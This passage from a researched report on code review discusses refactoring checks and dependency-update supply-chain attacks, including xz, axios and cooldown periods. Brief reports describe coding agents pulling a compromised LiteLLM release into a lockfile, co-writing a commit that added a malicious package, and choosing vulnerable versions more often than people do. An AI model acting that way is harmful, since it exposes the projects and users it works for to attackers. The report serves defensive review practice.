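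Other experiments leave mixed changes out by design. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes to see whether labelling code as AI-written affects how people read it. It excluded mixed changes because they might lead participants to concentrate on some parts of the code for reasons unrelated to the label. That suited its purpose, but a test of splitting would need to measure whether mixed changes draw attention away from some edits.

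### An experiment that could settle the question

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviews 50 recent documents about changing or replacing pull requests to cope with coding agents. None of the measurements in those documents tested whether a proposed change improves review. Treude and Baltes are planning an experiment in which developers will review agent-written code with the diff alone, or with the agent's prompt, a short summary of its reasons, or a full record of its session. They will count defects and false alarms, time the reviews, and check whether each decision to accept or reject was correct. The same measures would suit a test of splitting equally well, but none of the four versions splits the diff.

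A test of splitting could use a realistic mixed change of perhaps 1,000 lines, containing one consequential edit that the description doesn't mention. One group of developers would review the change whole, and another would review the same edits in parts. A third group could review the whole change but be asked to match every edit to a stated purpose. If the third group did as well as the second, teams could get the benefit of splitting without the work. A fourth group could review parts produced by an automatic tool, including any mistakes it made in splitting the change.

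Some participants should review a change whose hidden edit is unrelated to the rest, like the refund limit, and others a change whose hidden edit depends on a legitimate one, like the line that marks unaddressed orders as paid. If splitting helps only with the unrelated kind, an average over both could hide the benefit. Some participants should also receive a change with no hidden edit, so that the researchers can count false alarms and unnecessary rejections.

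Participants should know only that they are reviewing code. In *Less is More*, merely mentioning security had a large effect on what reviewers found, and a hint like that could mask any effect of splitting. Each person should contribute only one review to the main comparison, because anyone who has found one hidden edit will look for another. Whoever grades the comments shouldn't know which version the reviewer saw.

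The number of participants depends on how small an improvement the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 40% of reviewers notice the edit in the whole change and 60% notice it in the parts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

people. The JPacman experiment had 14. Two groups of this size would be a demanding but realistic project, given that Braz and colleagues recruited 150 participants. The researchers could also give a random half of each group a tight deadline. That would measure the effect of time pressure without any extra participants, although they would need many more to find out whether splitting helps more under pressure than without it.

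If splitting raised the share only from 40% to 50%, each group would need about 385 people to detect the difference. An experiment of realistic size could therefore miss an improvement that would be valuable to a company with thousands of reviews a year. Automated reviewers are much easier to test, because a researcher can give the same model thousands of changes, both whole and split. The results might not hold for human reviewers, or even for the next version of the model.

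## Checking a refactoring for changes of behaviour

A refactoring is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and a reviewer can test whether it does. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) counts as behaviour the results a program calculates, its errors, its timing and anything else observable from outside the program.

The claim can fail on a single line. Gröninger, Souza and Pradel (2024), in *ChangeGuard*, give an example from Scrapy, a Python program for collecting web pages. A developer made an edit under the message "Simplify retry_times assignment statement". With shorter names, it looks like this:

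```diff
-limit = general_limit
-if "limit" in request:
-    limit = request["limit"]
+limit = request.get("limit") or general_limit
```

Both versions are meant to use the request's own retry limit if it has one, and the general limit otherwise. But Python treats 0 as false, so when a request's limit is 0, meaning no retries, the new line ignores it and uses the general limit. The developers noticed and fixed the mistake several days later.

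### How often refactoring comes with other work

In 2009, researchers read 40 commits to Eclipse, a widely used programming environment, and found refactoring in 17. Eleven of those 17 also changed the program's behaviour. The researchers had chosen 20 of the 40 commits because their messages contained a word like "move" or "rename", which only about a tenth of Eclipse's commits do. After correcting for this, they estimated that 30% of all commits mixed refactoring with changes of behaviour and 3% were pure refactorings.

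Commit messages were a poor guide to what the commits contained. Of the 20 commits whose messages included a word suggesting refactoring, six were pure refactorings, five were mixed, eight contained no refactoring, and one changed only spacing or comments. This is a small sample from one project, but it is a reason to check a change even when its message describes it as a refactoring.

Agents also refactor often. Watanabe and colleagues found refactoring in 24.9% of the pull requests that developers made with Claude Code and 14.9% of those they made without it. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a refactoring detector on 14,998 agent-written commits to Java projects; OpenAI's Codex wrote 89% of the commits. The detector found 51,412 refactorings, 36.6% of them in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. This suggests that some commits mixed refactoring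 with other changes, though nobody read them to confirm it.

The true share of unannounced refactorings is probably higher, because the keyword list includes "fix" and "add". A commit that contains a refactoring counts as announcing it even if the message is only "Fix crash".

Horikawa and colleagues also report that agents refactor much more in commits whose messages mention refactoring. But the commits without such a message include 9,209 that contain no refactoring. Excluding those, commits that don't mention refactoring average about 10 refactorings each, compared with about 8 for commits that do. A few very large commits may have raised either average. Still, an agent's commit can contain a lot of refactoring that its message doesn't mention.

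### One altered condition among 300 lines

Suppose the developers of the online shop receive a pull request with 300 changed lines and this description: "Rename order.total to order.amount_due and move the pricing functions from orders.py to pricing.py. No change in behavior." Somewhere in the diff are these lines:

```diff
 orders.py
-def discount(order):
-    if order.total >= 100 and not order.on_sale:
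-        return order.total * 0.1
-    return 0

 pricing.py
+def discount(order):
+    if order.amount_due >= 100 or not order.on_sale:
+        return order.amount_due * 0.1
+    return 0
```

The word `and` has become `or`. The two versions are close together here, but in the real diff they could be hundreds of lines apart. Most review tools, including GitHub and Gerrit, compare text line by line. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) point out in *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* that such a diff shows only additions and deletions. A moved function therefore looks like a deletion in one file and new code in another. The rename makes the changed word even harder to notice, because the reviewer expects this line to look different.

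The change has 150 removed lines and 150 added ones. A reviewer who compares them in pairs will find 149 correct pairs and one bad one, all in the same two colors. It's much easier to account for the correct ones first:

| Step | Lines accounted for | Lines left |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rename on the old code | 180 | 120 |
| Recognise lines that only moved | 110 | 10 |
| Read the updated imports in four files | 8 | 2 |

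The two remaining lines are the old condition and the new one. There are four kinds of order to consider:

| Order | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more, full price | Discount | Discount |
| 100 or more, on sale | No discount | Discount |
| Under 100, full price | No discount | Discount |
| Under 100, on sale | No discount | No discount |

The shop would now give 10% off to most of its customers.

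### Repeating a mechanical edit

If a tool can make the edit, the reviewer can run that tool on the old code and compare the result with the submission:

```
git switch --detach <base>      # the code before the change
                                # now run the rename tool
git add -A
git diff --cached -R <branch>   # what the tool does not account for
```

If the comparison shows no differences, the submission is exactly what the tool produces. Any difference comes from either a manual edit or the author's use of a different version of the tool. The check usually takes a few minutes, even for thousands of lines. It also works if an agent did the renaming without a tool, since the reviewer can still use an ordinary one for the comparison. The reviewer should use their own copy of the tool, because a script submitted with the change is unreviewed code.

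The check doesn't catch the refactoring tool's own mistakes. Gröninger and colleagues tested RIdiom, a tool that rewrites Python code in a more conventional style. In one case it deleted a loop that filled a lookup table. Running RIdiom again would presumably delete the loop again, and the comparison would show no difference. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found more than 20 previously unknown bugs in the refactoring features of the programming environments Eclipse and NetBeans.

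The comparison also can't reveal a line that should have changed but didn't. If the template for the shop's confirmation email takes the price from `order.total`, a tool that renames `total` in Python code may skip the template, and the email may go out without a price. Searching the whole project for the old name (`git grep -w total`) takes seconds and would find the missed reference.

There doesn't seem to be any published measurement of how many bad edits this check exposes.

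### Diffs that recognise moves and renames

`git diff --color-moved` gives moved lines their own colors. It matches only identical text, so an altered line in a moved function keeps the ordinary color and stands out. In the shop example, this works only after the reviewer has repeated the rename, because many of the moved lines differ until then.

Moving a line can also do harm, even if its text stays the same. If a permission check used to run before a refund and now runs after it, the check no longer prevents an unauthorised refund. The reviewer still has to look at where moved lines have gone.

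More sophisticated tools compare the grammatical structure of the code instead of its text. Many of them have trouble with refactorings because they match each piece of old code with only one piece of new code, and only within one file. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis give an example from Alluxio, a data storage system, in which a developer replaced two copies of the same code with one shared function. GumTree, a well-known structural diff tool, matched one copy with the new function and the other with unrelated new code. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis also cite a study in which GumTree made inaccurate matches in 20% to 29% of file revisions.

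Their own tool, an extension of RefactoringMiner, can match several old pieces of code with one new piece and follow code between files. It recognises refactorings from the matched statements, so a reviewer can concentrate on the remaining changes. On a benchmark of 800 bug-fixing commits and 188 refactoring commits, it matched code considerably more accurately than the other tools, especially in the refactoring commits. They also built the benchmark, which measures whether code is matched correctly, not whether anyone notices a harmful edit. The tool is mainly useful for Java. Horikawa and colleagues note that RefDiff, a multi-language alternative, recognises substantially fewer kinds of refactoring.

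Recognising a refactoring doesn't establish that it is safe. Ayub and colleagues give an example from an Apache project, which in simplified form looks like this:

```diff
-List<String> copy = new ArrayList<>();
-for (String token : tokens) copy.add(token);
-return copy;
+return Arrays.asList(tokens);
```

This edit changes the code's behaviour, although it looks like a routine removal of an unnecessary variable. The code used to return an independent copy of the list and now returns a fixed-size view of the program's internal data. Callers now get an error if they add an item, and they also alter the internal data if they replace one.

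PurityChecker, another extension of RefactoringMiner, checks whether a refactoring is pure by testing each altered statement against a set of rules. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a benchmark of refactoring tasks, reports that the tool has an average precision of 95% (the share of its positive results that are right) and a recall of 88% (the share of real cases it finds). The tool did much worse on the 183 commits in Ayub and colleagues' study, where it gave no result for 65%. Their percentages imply that it classified 38 of the other 64 correctly. One likely reason for the worse results is that they assessed whole commits, which can contain a pure refactoring alongside other changes.

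The remainder can also be large when nothing is wrong. Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, took 100 pairs of Java methods that do the same thing and measured how much of the difference RefactoringMiner could explain:

| Method | Difference explained |
|---|---|
| One pass | 20.0% |
| Matching the names first, then repeated passes | 33.9% |
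| The same, plus 67 further kinds of harmless edit | 77.5% |

The researchers found and applied the 67 further kinds by hand, so no tool can yet produce the last result. The pairs came from a large collection of open-source code, and the code within a pair could use quite different logic, so a real refactoring would probably leave less of the difference unexplained. The second row suggests that it is useful to apply the refactorings the tool has found and then run it again on the smaller difference.

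### Comparing compiled output

Some edits to source code don't change the instructions that a compiler produces from it. In C, this is normally true of edits to comments, spacing and the names of local variables. A reviewer can check by compiling both versions with the same compiler and settings, without debugging information, and comparing the resulting files byte by byte. If the files are identical, the compiled program can't behave differently, an assurance that reading and testing can't give for a whole program.

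A difference, however, proves very little, because moving a function usually changes its position in the output, which may also contain line numbers or the compilation date. The method therefore suits tidying and local renames, but is of little use for a change like the shop's.

An identical result covers only what the compiler processed, so it can miss changes to settings files, build scripts, or code for another operating system that this build left out. A team should compile the program for every system it supports, or at least know which ones it has skipped.

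Python's compiled form keeps the names of variables, so even a local rename alters it. For a change that only reformats code, comparing the syntax trees works instead:

```python
ast.dump(ast.parse(old)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(new))
```

If this is true, the two files differ only in spacing, comments and similar details that don't normally affect the program.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

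Most teams rely on their existing tests to catch a refactoring that changes behaviour. Microsoft engineers surveyed by Tao, Dang and colleagues in *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?* warned that how well this works depends heavily on whether the tests cover the change.

Even a test that runs the altered line can miss the mistake. Suppose the shop has two tests for discounts, one with a full-price order of 150 and one with a sale order of 50. Both tests run the altered condition, and together they cover both outcomes. But these are the two kinds of order that the old and new versions treat alike, so both tests pass.

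Gröninger and colleagues measured how often existing tests expose changes in behaviour. They manually labelled 224 changes to single functions in popular Python projects and found that 131 changed behaviour. For 92 of those, there was no usable test result, for instance because the old version would no longer build. The projects' tests exposed 10 of the other 39, or about a quarter.

New tests can fill some of the gaps. *A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis* (2018) describes SafeRefactor, which generates tests for unchanged methods and runs them on the code before and after the change. Unchanged methods are convenient because a test that calls a renamed method won't run on both versions.

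In half of the commits that Ayub and colleagues studied, no other code in the project called the changed code. Their tool, SemaDiff, gets around this problem by having a language model write a small new class that calls the changed code through methods available in both versions. The model then writes tests for that class, and SemaDiff runs them on both versions and counts any difference in the results as a change of behaviour. The new classes helped expose 98% of the changes that SemaDiff found, compared with about 15% for the projects' own code.

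ChangeGuard, from Gröninger and colleagues, runs the old and new versions of a single function outside the program. When the function needs a value from elsewhere, a model predicts a plausible one for both versions to use. ChangeGuard then compares what they return, which errors they raise and which outside functions they call.

| Check | Changes of behavior found | False alarms on harmless changes |
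|---|---|---|
| Projects' own tests | 10 of 131 (8%) | 2 of 93 |
| ChangeGuard | 91 of 131 (69%) | 27 of 93 |
| SemaDiff | 53 of 95 (56%) | 0 of 88 |
| GPT-5 reading the diff | 87 of 95 (92%) | 16 of 88 |

The first two rows come from Python functions and the other two from Java commits, so rows can be compared only within each pair. The counts for GPT-5 are calculated from the published percentages.

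A test that gives different results on the two versions provides the reviewer with a specific input to examine, but matching results are much weaker evidence that behaviour is unchanged. Of the 60 changes ChangeGuard classified as probably harmless, 12 changed behaviour. For SemaDiff, the published figures imply 37 of 123. About half of all the changes in each sample altered behaviour. That share is presumably lower among refactorings made in good faith, so a "probably harmless" classification would be correct more often.

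ChangeGuard's false alarms are a particular problem for refactorings. Twenty-one of the 27 occurred because an edit moved, removed or altered a call to another function, which is a normal part of restructuring code.

Surprisingly, a model reading the diff found more changes of behaviour than the tests did. The labelling may have helped it, because Ayub and colleagues counted any added functionality as a change of behaviour, even making a private method public. Such a change is easy to see in a diff but hard to expose with a test that has to run on both versions. About one in six of the model's alarms was false. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* presents a similar check as a complement to tests. A sensible combination would be to let a model pick out suspicious edits and then write a test for each one.

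These methods assume that behavior should stay the same, but a mixed change is meant to alter some of it. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that runs generated tests on the old and new versions of the code, then uses the pull request's description to classify each difference as intended or unintended. In one case, a pull request meant to make some statistical functions accept more kinds of array also changed their results for the same data, and the developers had merged it without noticing.

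### Proving that two functions are equivalent

A proof that a refactoring preserves behaviour covers every possible input, including inputs nobody thought to test. As Gröninger and colleagues note, no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. But a reviewer can often prove it for small functions without loops or outside calls by dividing the inputs into a few cases.

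The table of four kinds of order was a proof of this sort, and it showed that the two conditions are not equivalent. Scrapy's retry limit also needs only a few cases. Both versions use the general limit if the request has no limit of its own, and both use the request's limit if it is 1 or more. The versions differ if the request's limit is 0.

For longer conditions, a program called an SMT solver can search for an input on which the two functions give different results. The reviewer first translates both functions into logical formulas. The solver may then find such an input, prove that none exists, or give up after a time limit. Any input it finds makes a good test for the project to keep.

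The proof is reliable only if the description of the functions is accurate. For example, `(a + b) / 2` and `a + (b - a) / 2` give the same midpoint for whole numbers of any size when `a` is no larger than `b`. On a computer that stores numbers in a fixed amount of space, however, `a + b` can be too large to store, and the first formula then gives a wrong answer. If the description omits this limit, the proof would wrongly show that the formulas are equivalent. A proof about one function also doesn't cover what the change did elsewhere. Writing the description takes time and some skill, so it makes most sense for short functions that determine something important, such as a price or a permission.

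### Whether these tools help reviewers

Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on whether reviewers catch more changes of behaviour with a refactoring-aware diff. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite experiments in which structural diffs helped professional developers understand complex changes. But in the JPacman experiment, reviewers who received the refactoring separately from the feature found no more defects than the others.

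Researchers have been building such tools for years. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes ReviewFactor, which separates five types of refactoring from other edits, and notes that most studies propose and evaluate tools. *Deciphering Refactoring Branch Dynamics in Modern Code Review* (2024) cites a literature review calling for more surveys to assess existing tools. The case for using them therefore rests on line counts like those in the shop example, where 10 lines remained out of 300. A reviewer will probably read 10 lines more carefully than 300, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

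### Refactorings that prepare a feature

Some refactorings look pointless without the feature they prepare for. A developer might move the shop's discount rule into its own function only because the next edit will add a second rule for members. A reviewer who sees only the move can't judge whether the new structure is any good.

A reviewer may need to see a new feature to understand the refactoring that prepares for it, but the two don't have to be in a single diff. Combining them makes it harder to check the refactoring for changes of behaviour, because the feature is supposed to change behaviour. The author can put the refactoring in the first commit and the feature in the second. The reviewer then runs the checks on the first, reads the second to see what the new structure is for, and decides about both. If the reviewer rejects the feature, the team can drop the refactoring too.

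A preparatory commit can add a parameter that has no use until the feature exists, such as `member`, without changing behavior, provided its default value produces the old results. Existing calls then behave as before, and the checks still work. A new pricing method that rounds differently from the old one changes behavior however the author divides the work, so the description should list the differences instead of calling the change a refactoring.

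When an agent's change can't be divided, Horikawa and colleagues recommend that the review tool show edits that change behaviour separately from restructuring. They also want the agent to report which callers the refactoring affects, which tests and comparisons it ran, and what those didn't cover. A reviewer should rerun at least some of these checks.

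## Checking a dependency update

When checking a dependency update, a reviewer first has to find the code that will run, whereas a refactoring's code is all in the diff, even if it is hard to read.

### What the diff shows

Suppose the online shop's website is a JavaScript project that uses an outside package, `example-labels`, and someone updates it:

```diff
 package.json
-    "example-labels": "2.4.0",
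+    "example-labels": "2.5.0",
```

`package.json` is the project's manifest, where developers list the packages they want and the versions they will accept. Those packages usually need other packages that aren't listed in the manifest. The lockfile, a generated file, records the exact version of every package in the project, including these indirect ones. npm's lockfile normally also records each package's download address and a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. The checksum ensures that everyone gets the same file, but it doesn't show whether that file is malicious.

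The lockfile can change even if the manifest doesn't. Many manifests accept a range of versions, so a new release can enter the project when somebody regenerates the lockfile. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a coding agent that updated a lockfile while LiteLLM, a package the project used, was compromised. The update downloaded and ran the malicious version. The company noticed only because of unusual system load.

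Neither file contains the package's code, which maintainers upload to a registry such as npm, often after a build step that translates or compresses it. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, point out that the registry's copy may differ from the source repository. So someone who reads only the repository may not have read the code that will run.

Some packages also have install scripts, which run as soon as a package manager installs the package. A developer who installs an update just to test it may already have run an attacker's code. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that version 12 of npm's package manager turned these scripts off by default in July 2026, and projects now list the packages they allow to run them. A new entry in that list deserves a reviewer's attention. Blocking install scripts doesn't make a package safe,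 because its code still runs when the program loads it, as happened with ETHcode's added dependency.

### From two lines to 3,200

The shop's pull request is described as "Update example-labels to 2.5.0 to fix blurry barcodes." It changes 140 lines: 2 in the manifest, 126 in the lockfile, 4 that adapt the shop's code to the new version, and 8 that change delivery prices. The price changes belong in another pull request. The 4 lines that adapt the code should stay, because the shop wouldn't work with the new version without them.

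The reviewer then lists all eight packages that the lockfile adds or changes: the requested upgrade, four other upgrades, and three packages the project has never used. Someone who looks only at the requested upgrade is most likely to miss the new packages. In March 2026, attackers published bad versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads. Vanderlee and Carrera report that the malicious code came in through a new dependency, which a list of added packages would have included.

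To check that the lockfile follows from the manifest, the reviewer can regenerate it from the old one:

```
git switch --detach <base>               # the project before the change
git checkout <branch> -- package.json    # only the new manifest
npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts
git diff <branch> -- package-lock.json   # what the manifest does not explain
```

Here, two of the upgrades don't appear in the regenerated file. The author probably ran a general update, and the reviewer can ask them to submit those two separately. Such differences can be innocent, since a new version of a package may have come out in the meantime, but an unexpected download address is more worrying.

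Six packages remain. The reviewer can use `npm diff` to compare the published versions of an updated package, but has to read each newly added package in full. The diffs and new packages total 3,200 lines, which the reviewer compares with each package's source repository at the commit the maintainers released from.

| Step | Result | Left to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Separate other edits | 8 lines go elsewhere | 132 lines of diff |
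| List the packages | 5 upgrades, 3 additions | 8 packages |
| Regenerate the lockfile | 2 upgrades unexplained and removed | 6 packages |
| Get the published code | New and changed lines | 3,200 lines |
| Compare with the repositories | 2,900 lines match | 300 lines |
| Rebuild the generated files | 280 lines match | 20 lines |

The last 20 lines are an install script in one of the new packages, published two days ago. The script downloads a program and runs it. Legitimate packages sometimes do this too, for instance to fetch a version that suits the user's processor. But this script is missing from the repository, and sharper barcodes don't obviously require it. The reviewer should hold the update and ask the package's maintainers about the script.

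The 2,900 matching lines may not be safe either. Searching all the new code for network access is worthwhile, because a harmful line might not run until the shop prints a label.

Few teams can do all of this by hand for every update. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes how Datadog extended its automated reviewer to packages. The reviewer examines only the code that is new since the previous version. A cheap model screens the code, and a more capable one investigates anything suspicious. The company reports that the system caught 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages, though these were known attacks, as in its earlier tests. The estimated cost was about 2.5 cents for a package of median size, so price is not a major obstacle to scanning every update.

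Keeping updates separate is harder to justify when there are many of them. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026) gives the example of GCToolkit, a Java library in which 92 of 578 commits were version changes by Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates. GitHub recommends combining such updates into monthly batches, which saves a lot of routine work but makes it harder to see which update added a new package. A reasonable compromise is to batch the updates that add no packages or install scripts and review the others one at a time.

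### The xz Utils compromise

The attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, is a well-known example of why it helps to compare a package with its repository. In 2024, people discovered that someone trusted with the project had put a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, in its releases. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes the attacker's access to a long campaign of pressure on the maintainer to hand over control.

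In the xz attack, the released archive didn't match the source repository. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites research that traces the attack to small edits in build scripts, which control how source code becomes a finished program. It also cites a study that found xz embedded in tens of thousands of packages in major Linux distributions.

A reviewer who read every commit in the repository would still have missed part of the attack. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed a difference, but perhaps not a suspicious one, since archives of C programs routinely contain generated build scripts that the repository lacks. The reviewer would have had to regenerate those scripts and compare them with the ones in the archive, as with the 280 lines in the shop example.

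A second reviewer inside the project is a weaker safeguard if the attacker is one of the maintainers. People who use a package can at least notice when somebody new starts publishing its releases. Projects need new maintainers over time, so the change isn't evidence of an attack, but it's a good reason to examine the next release more closely.

### How much of an update anyone has reviewed

If published code matches its repository, the reviewer knows where it came from but not whether a second person read it. Imtiaz and Williams tried to check this for the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, using up to ten recent updates per package as of 2021. Their tool, Depdive, traced each changed line to a commit and looked for signs that someone other than the author had reviewed it.

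Of 24,610 updates, 11.0% had been fully reviewed, 52.5% had been partially reviewed, and 36.5% had not been reviewed at all. In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code had been reviewed. On npm, the median was 5.9%.

Depdive could overstate how much code was reviewed, because it counted a commit as reviewed if somebody other than its author had merged it, whether or not that person read it closely. But it missed reviews outside GitHub and couldn't trace JavaScript that a package's build had translated from another language. The translated code may have affected the npm figure, though the median was still only 6.1% among npm updates whose files were all in the repository. The data are nearly five years old, so the share may have changed.

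Some of the unreviewed edits were minor. When Imtiaz and Williams showed maintainers their results, 15 objected that the unreviewed commits had changed only configuration or documentation. The maintainers' examples included the package manifest, where an attacker would add a malicious dependency.

In 20.1% of the updates that Depdive could analyse, the published package contained at least one file that was missing from the repository. The share was 34.7% on npm and 34.3% on PyPI, the main Python registry, but only 1.9% on Crates.io, the registry for Rust. Many of these files had a legitimate origin, such as a compiler, so an extra file in an npm package is a weak warning sign, though a stronger one if earlier versions had none. About half of the packages with such files had them in only some of their updates, and Imtiaz and Williams suggest checking the files by hand when they first appear.

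Depdive failed on 26.4% of the selected updates, most often because the repository had no marker for the commit behind the release. A team that requires this comparison will need to decide how to handle updates where it isn't possible.

### How attackers got into the packages

The retrospective survey that covers xz lists 18 compromises from 2024 and 2025 and classifies each by how the attacker first got in:

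| Way in | Compromises |
|---|---|
| Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up login details) | 5 |
| Automated workflows with too much access | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 2 |
| Control handed to the attacker | 2 |
| Expired web domains and abandoned usernames | 1 |
| Uncertain: exposed credentials or a handover | 3 |

Stolen or exposed credentials account for seven of the 18 cases, or up to ten if the uncertain ones are included. It is unclear whether one of the phishing attempts succeeded. None of the 18 began with a reviewer approving a harmful edit, so a rule on splitting changes probably wouldn't have prevented any of them.

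The workflow cases come closest because a pull request or a comment on one could trigger the attack, though nobody had to approve anything. The project's automation ran the attacker's text or code with access to the project's secrets, in most cases through a GitHub setting called `pull_request_target`. A reviewer can look for that setting in any change to a project's workflow files.

The survey excludes packages that were malicious from the start and programs that no other software depends on. ETHcode's compromise involved both, so the survey would not have counted it. The survey therefore suggests that attackers rarely compromise widely used packages through approved edits, but it provides little evidence about extensions and applications.

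Evidence for 2026 is less systematic. Vanderlee and Carrera don't count incidents by how attackers got in, but they attribute the axios compromise to attackers who tricked a maintainer and took over the account. They also report that one group used `pull_request_target`, among other methods, in a series of attacks between February and May. They mention one case of a different kind, in which a coding agent co-wrote a commit that added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project.

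How an attacker compromised a package makes little difference to the projects that use it. The bad code reaches them as a new version, often in a pull request that someone can still check. Stolen passwords are therefore a reason to review updates carefully, even though splitting changes can't prevent the theft.

### What happens to updates from bots and agents

Projects merge most of the updates that bots propose, though the rates vary. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which developers merged 65% of Dependabot's security updates, most within a day. The rate for Greenkeeper, an older bot, was 32%. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found that maintainers of Galaxy, a project that makes software for scientific data analysis, merged 69% of Dependabot's pull requests and 89%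 of those from people.

Merge rates may depend on the choice of bot or how a project configures it. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports that nf-core, another scientific software community, merged 72% of pull requests from Dependabot, 98% from the rival bot Renovate, and 97% from people.

These rates don't measure how carefully anyone checked the updates. For example, a maintainer may reject an update because a newer one has replaced it. The median Dependabot update took 8 hours to merge in Galaxy and 13 hours in nf-core, but most of that time was presumably spent waiting.

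Projects sometimes merge dependency updates that nobody has looked at. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that about 14% of 1,462 popular repositories had used GitHub's automatic merging for at least one Dependabot update. This feature merges an update once it meets the project's requirements, which don't have to include human approval.

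Coding agents also choose packages and versions. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that 2.46% of the versions agents introduced had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The comparison with people is rough because the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Looking up each new version in a vulnerability database takes little effort and would catch most of the vulnerable ones.

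It is less clear how often agents add packages. Singla and colleagues classified 45% of agents' 53,277 dependency edits as additions, but *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of agents' pull requests. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of edits and the second a share of pull requests. But if both figures held for the 33,596 pull requests in the first study, those that added packages would have added about 55 each on average. The two teams probably also counted additions differently.

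### Waiting before adopting an update

Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that the delay gives others time to discover a bad release. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately.

Several large attacks were short enough for a waiting period to work. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says malicious versions of chalk and debug, two very widely used npm packages, were available for about two hours in September 2025. Datadog Security Labs reports that malicious releases were available for roughly three hours in the axios attack and four in s1ngularity, an attack on the build tool Nx, and calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both. GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that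 waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

Those examples are biased in favor of waiting, since attacks discovered quickly are easier to find and count. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. Datadog Security Labs adds that harmful code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run on installation, and that attackers may learn to delay it until the waiting period ends.

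Automated scanners reduce the risk that an attack goes undiscovered while everybody waits to update, because the scanners don't have to wait. Doutre and colleagues report that Datadog's scanner detected a malicious release of the package node-ipc within five minutes.

The right length for the waiting period is uncertain. Vanderlee and Carrera advise at least 24 hours. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of the 1,462 repositories had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, before it became the default, and that seven days was the most common choice. They note that their study doesn't establish either three days or seven as optimal. One day would have been enough in the cases with known times, so the argument for a longer wait depends on slower discoveries, for which there are fewer figures.

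The drawback of waiting is that known flaws stay open longer. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that nearly a quarter of packages still relied on vulnerable or outdated versions, and identified slow adoption of fixes as a primary cause of prolonged exposure. It also reported a median of 59 months between the first release affected by a vulnerability and its fix, so a three-day wait is very short by comparison.

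But the danger in those months rises once the flaw is public and attackers know where to look. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of Java packages, reports that a fix sometimes comes out before the flaw is publicly announced, and that some projects adopt it before the announcement while others don't. A waiting period before updating uses up some of that time.

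The evidence therefore supports waiting for routine updates and making an exception for security fixes. The reviewer should confirm in a public vulnerability database that an update is a security fix, since an attacker can also write "urgent security fix" in a release note. Unannounced fixes must wait with the routine updates, unless the team exempts certain packages. A few repositories in Tanaka and colleagues' study had such exemptions for cryptographic libraries, which may need fixes quickly.

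A waiting period in Dependabot's settings applies only to Dependabot. A person or agent who runs the package manager directly can still install a release that is minutes old, so the package manager needs its own setting. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that some older package managers silently ignore this setting. Dependabot's setting can also fail unnoticed. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository where it was written as `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so it had no effect.

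Reviewers can also check publication dates themselves. In the shop example, the package with the unexplained install script was two days old, so a three-day waiting period would have held back the update before anyone read its code. If the update had contained a confirmed security fix, the team might have had good reason to skip the wait and use its emergency approval. Even then, the reviewer could have listed the new packages and looked for install scripts in a few minutes.

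## Reviewing an urgent fix

During an outage, the reviewer of a fix may have minutes instead of hours, and everyone wants to know whether the fix will work. Anything else in the change can go live almost unread. Undoing whatever caused the failure, or switching it off, is usually safest. If neither is possible, the reviewer should let through only the lines the fix needs and send the rest to normal review. Somebody has to review the fix properly once the system is working again.

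### How urgent fixes differ from ordinary ones

Urgent fixes are common. *Hot Fixing Software* (2024), a survey of the research, cites a study in which 80% of the games examined had received urgent updates.

Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Fixing in the Wild*, compared urgent and regular fixes in a large collection of GitHub projects. Language models picked out the bug reports that described an emergency. The researchers then kept only those for which somebody opened a pull request within 12 hours and closed it within another 24. The strictest of their three models left 37 urgent pull requests:

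| Average per pull request | Urgent | Regular |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 2.7 | 4.9 |
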